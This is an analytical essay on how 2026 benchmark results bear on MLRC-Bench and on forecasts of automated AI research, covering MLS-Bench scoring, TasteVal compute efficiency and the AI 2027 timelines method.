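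## What do later results mean for forecasts of automated AI research?

Nobody appears to have published an MLRC-Bench score for a 2026 model. The 9.3% average therefore measures how well agents did at research in early 2025 but not how fast they are improving, so estimates of that rate have to come from other tests.

The sources most likely to have newer scores don't have any. Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue lists seven anonymous subjects, but five have averages that match those of the five original models, and the other two are probably GPT-4o with human ideas and GPT-4o with AI ideas. Inspect Evals uses the newer GPT-5 nano in its sample commands but reports results only for GPT-4o.

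A new score from Inspect Evals would also need a different baseline, because its automatic average leaves out rainfall prediction and machine unlearning, which the user must submit to Kaggle by hand. Gemini's original average on the remaining five tasks was 3.3, so a new model that averaged 9.3 on them would have done almost three times as well.

### Progress on engineering tests

On MLE-bench's public leaderboard, the medal rate rose from 8.6% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 76.0% for an entry named Pro2 Agent in November 2026. Both models and scaffolds improved over that time. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which presents a scaffold called Arbor that organises experiments as a tree of hypotheses, gives some idea of how much each matters. On MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 easier competitions, Arbor won medals in 81.8% with Gemini 3 Flash and 86.4% with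 GPT-5.5. The difference is a single competition, so with Arbor a small, fast model did almost as well as a much stronger one.

RE-Bench is closer to the work of an AI company than Kaggle contests are, and Claude Opus 4.6 already scores near the top of the benchmark's success scale. But its tasks are less varied than MLRC-Bench's. Zhang and colleagues point out that six of the seven concern language modelling.

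Agents have also become much better at turning someone else's idea into code. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and seven partners, reports scores on a version of PaperBench where agents write code for the methods in 20 published papers. Qwen3.8-Max scored 95.1 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3. This version grades the code without checking that it reproduces the papers' results, and a full paper gives far more detail than MLRC-Bench's summaries of human ideas. But GPT-4o did badly on MLRC-Bench even with those summaries. A 2026 agent would probably lose far fewer points to faulty code, so it could score much higher on MLRC-Bench even if it were no more inventive.

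In PostTrainBench, an agent has to train a raw language model into a more useful one, which is a routine part of AI development. In July, Kimi (2026), the Chinese developer of the K3 model, reported scores of 28.4 for GPT-5.5 and 34.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. By November, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 43.8, according to *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report*.

Results are more uneven when agents have to improve on published research. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), agents start from the code of real research projects and try to beat the published results on 48 tasks. GPT-5 achieved an average normalised improvement of 10.3% with the ARG scaffold and 2.6% with the Modular scaffold. These figures aren't comparable with the 9.3% on MLRC-Bench, because the scales differ. But the gains were concentrated in a few tasks, as Gemini's were on MLRC-Bench. Across eight combinations of model and scaffold, the five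 best tasks accounted for between 58.0% and 97.8% of all gains, and the median task showed no gain in six of the eight.

GPT-5 also benefited from extra time, beating the published result in 33.9% of runs with a six-hour limit and 49.0% with a longer one. GPT-4o had gained little from extra time on MLE-bench. MLRC-Bench's time limits may therefore hold back newer agents more than they held back the agents of 2025.

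Better scaffolds may improve agents' performance less in the future than they have so far. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 research tasks and finds that a simple greedy search, which always builds on the best version so far, nearly matches the best tree search. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a version of AIDE scored above all six on the same tasks, but the margins between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. If the best scaffolds now perform about equally well, another jump like the one GPT-4o showed with AIDE instead of MLAB is unlikely.

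### A larger test of new methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to measure the same ability as MLRC-Bench, but with 20 times as many tasks. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, including meta-learning, unlearning and weather forecasting. On each task the agent may change only one part of a system, such as the optimiser or the loss function. It cannot alter the shared training settings, and the software rejects models that are too large, so a gain should come from the method itself.

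The agent gets complete code for at least three strong human methods and has to devise a better one. It has 20 actions, of which at most three can be tests, and no web search. Each method runs in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, to check that it generalizes, whereas MLRC-Bench usually has one hidden test.

On each metric, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. If the metric has a ceiling, such as 100% accuracy, the formula is

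score = 100 × [(agent − worst) ÷ (ceiling − worst)]^γ

where γ is set so that the best human method gets exactly 50. Suppose the worst human method is 50% accurate and the best 90%. Then γ is about 3.1, and an agent with 70% accuracy, halfway between them, scores about 6. With the same two methods as baseline and top human, it would score 50 on MLRC-Bench. The two benchmarks' numbers are therefore not comparable.

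Lyu and colleagues combine the scores from the settings with a geometric mean, so failing in any one setting sharply lowers a method's task score. Scores of 50, 50 and 2 give a task score of 17, whereas an ordinary average would give 34.

| All 140 tasks, May 2026 | First test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
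| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |

The human average is below 50 because different methods win on different metrics and settings. No agent matched it overall, but Claude's final submissions beat it in two of the 12 areas, robotics and optimisation, and Gemini's beat it in three. The agents compete with published methods that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce, while MLRC-Bench compares agents with the winner of a contest.

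Newer models have done better on MLS-Bench Lite, a 30-task subset of MLS-Bench. The July scores below come from Kimi and the November ones from *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report*, which appears to use the same subset.

| MLS-Bench Lite | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.8 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2 | 46.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 49.8 |
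| Claude Fable 5 | 49.9 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 50.0 |

The best human method on any one metric scores 50, so averages near 50 suggest that the leading agents now roughly match the human methods they are shown. The comparison is loose because the human average depends on which tasks are included, and the 42.6 applies to the full set. Kimi also ran the models in commercial coding scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, so its scores don't continue the series from May.

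A bigger problem with treating a score of about 50 as evidence of invention is that an agent could match the human score by copying the best human method it was shown. Lyu and colleagues asked for new methods, but experts who read the May submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the supplied methods and presented the result as new. Across all five models, submissions that resembled the stronger human methods tended to score higher. Scores well above the human level would be much better evidence that agents can invent methods, but the published averages are not that high.

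### Evidence from research practice

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. MLRC-Bench can't measure this skill separately, because a badly chosen experiment and a bug in the code both lower the same score. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

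That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, models matched the best expert attempts around mid-2026, a few months after the models that Lyu and colleagues tested were released.

AI companies also have evidence from their own work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers work the company needed done, whereas MLRC-Bench uses a fixed set of contest problems. It does not measure how good the resulting methods were or how much faster the research went. In a narrower example from Kimi, an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation (rewriting low-level GPU programs to run faster) late in the model's development. This is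 engineering work with a clear measure of success, the kind of task on which agents do best.

### Is invention the bottleneck?

Lyu and colleagues think high engineering scores overstate progress towards automated research. In their view, agents still lack the insight to propose a method, choose informative tests and judge whether a result will hold at a larger scale.

The best evidence in these later results comes from an experiment on five language model pretraining tasks. Normally an agent could make three full-size training runs. In the experiment, it could divide the compute from two of those runs among up to 20 tests of various sizes, as a researcher with a limited budget might. This gave the agents more choice, but four of the five agents did worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget.

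Other help did not remove the problem either. Web search, background theory and detailed explanations of the human methods mostly brought modest gains, which ordinary rounds of refinement easily matched. Extra attempts raised scores on simpler tasks but soon stopped helping, and on a harder deep learning task they never enabled an agent to match the best human method.

If they are right, faster engineering can speed up research only so far. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, makes the limit precise. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

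1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If engineering takes up 80% of research time and AI does it ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time at all, research would go at most five times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 20%.

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic give more weight to engineering. Their timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, treats automated coding as the first major step towards automated research. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* describes a model trained to run machine learning experiments. The long-term goal is to speed up AI research and move towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

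The best argument for this view is that the other 20% need not stay fixed. When experiments are easy to set up, a laboratory can try many more ideas and depends less on guessing in advance which ones will work. This requires enough compute to run the experiments. The TasteVal result matters here because an agent that needs less than half the compute of the best expert attempt also eases that constraint.

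Low scores also go out of date quickly. On MLS-Bench Lite, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 11 points more than GPT-5.5 in the same scaffold. Lyu and colleagues' experiment on compute budgets used models from early 2026 or before, and found that they chose experiments badly. TasteVal suggests that choosing experiments has since become a strength of the best models. It is less clear that agents can now invent a method that holds up at a larger scale. Using compute efficiently doesn't show that they can, and on MLS-Bench the leading agents have only matched methods they could already see.

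The 9.3% figure is weak evidence for either side of the debate over forecasts of automated AI research, because the low scores of 2025 reflect poor engineering at least as much as a lack of invention.

### How a benchmark enters a forecast

One of the methods in the *AI 2027* timelines forecast starts from a benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimate when agents will saturate RE-Bench, meaning that they reach roughly the top of its scale. They then list what would still separate such an agent from a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the programming work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. The gaps include longer projects, larger codebases and work without quick feedback. In simplified form, the forecast is

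date of superhuman coder = date RE-Bench is saturated + time to close each remaining gap

Each term is a range of possible values. The model samples from these ranges many times to produce a spread of dates, and it accounts for AI speeding up the research.

With Claude Opus 4.6 near the top of RE-Bench, the first term is no longer very uncertain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the gaps, which Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate largely by judgement, so the forecast date can stay uncertain even after a benchmark is saturated.

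In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. AI research is only one of those occupations, so it could be automated much earlier than the full milestone.

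MLRC-Bench would fit a later stage of the *AI 2027* forecast than RE-Bench does. The forecast's "superhuman coder" only has to carry out research ideas, while the later "superhuman AI researcher" also has to come up with good ones, which MLRC-Bench is at least meant to test. But to use MLRC-Bench the way the forecast uses RE-Bench, a forecaster would need a rate of improvement, which one round of results cannot provide.

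The 2025 average score of 9.3 is equally consistent with very different rates of progress. Forecasters often assume that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the ratio of the score to the points remaining to 100, here 9.3 to 90.7, grows by a constant factor each year. If the ratio doubled every year, the average would reach 50 after 3.3 years, in 2028. If it grew tenfold every year, the average would have reached 50 around the beginning of 2026. The curve assumes a ceiling of 100, which MLRC-Bench doesn't have.

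The forecaster would also have to decide which score matters, since an AI system that scored well below 100 could still be very useful to a laboratory. RE-Bench makes this easier because METR timed its human experts, so an agent's score corresponds to a certain amount of expert time. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the winning teams worked, so an MLRC-Bench score can't be converted into expert time.

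MLRC-Bench could be more useful for checking a forecast's assumptions. A forecast based on RE-Bench extrapolates mainly from language modelling, where AI companies concentrate their effort. If the same agents did much worse on MLRC-Bench's tasks involving rainfall maps, video and product recommendations, that would be a reason to doubt that automated research will spread quickly from language models to the rest of machine learning.
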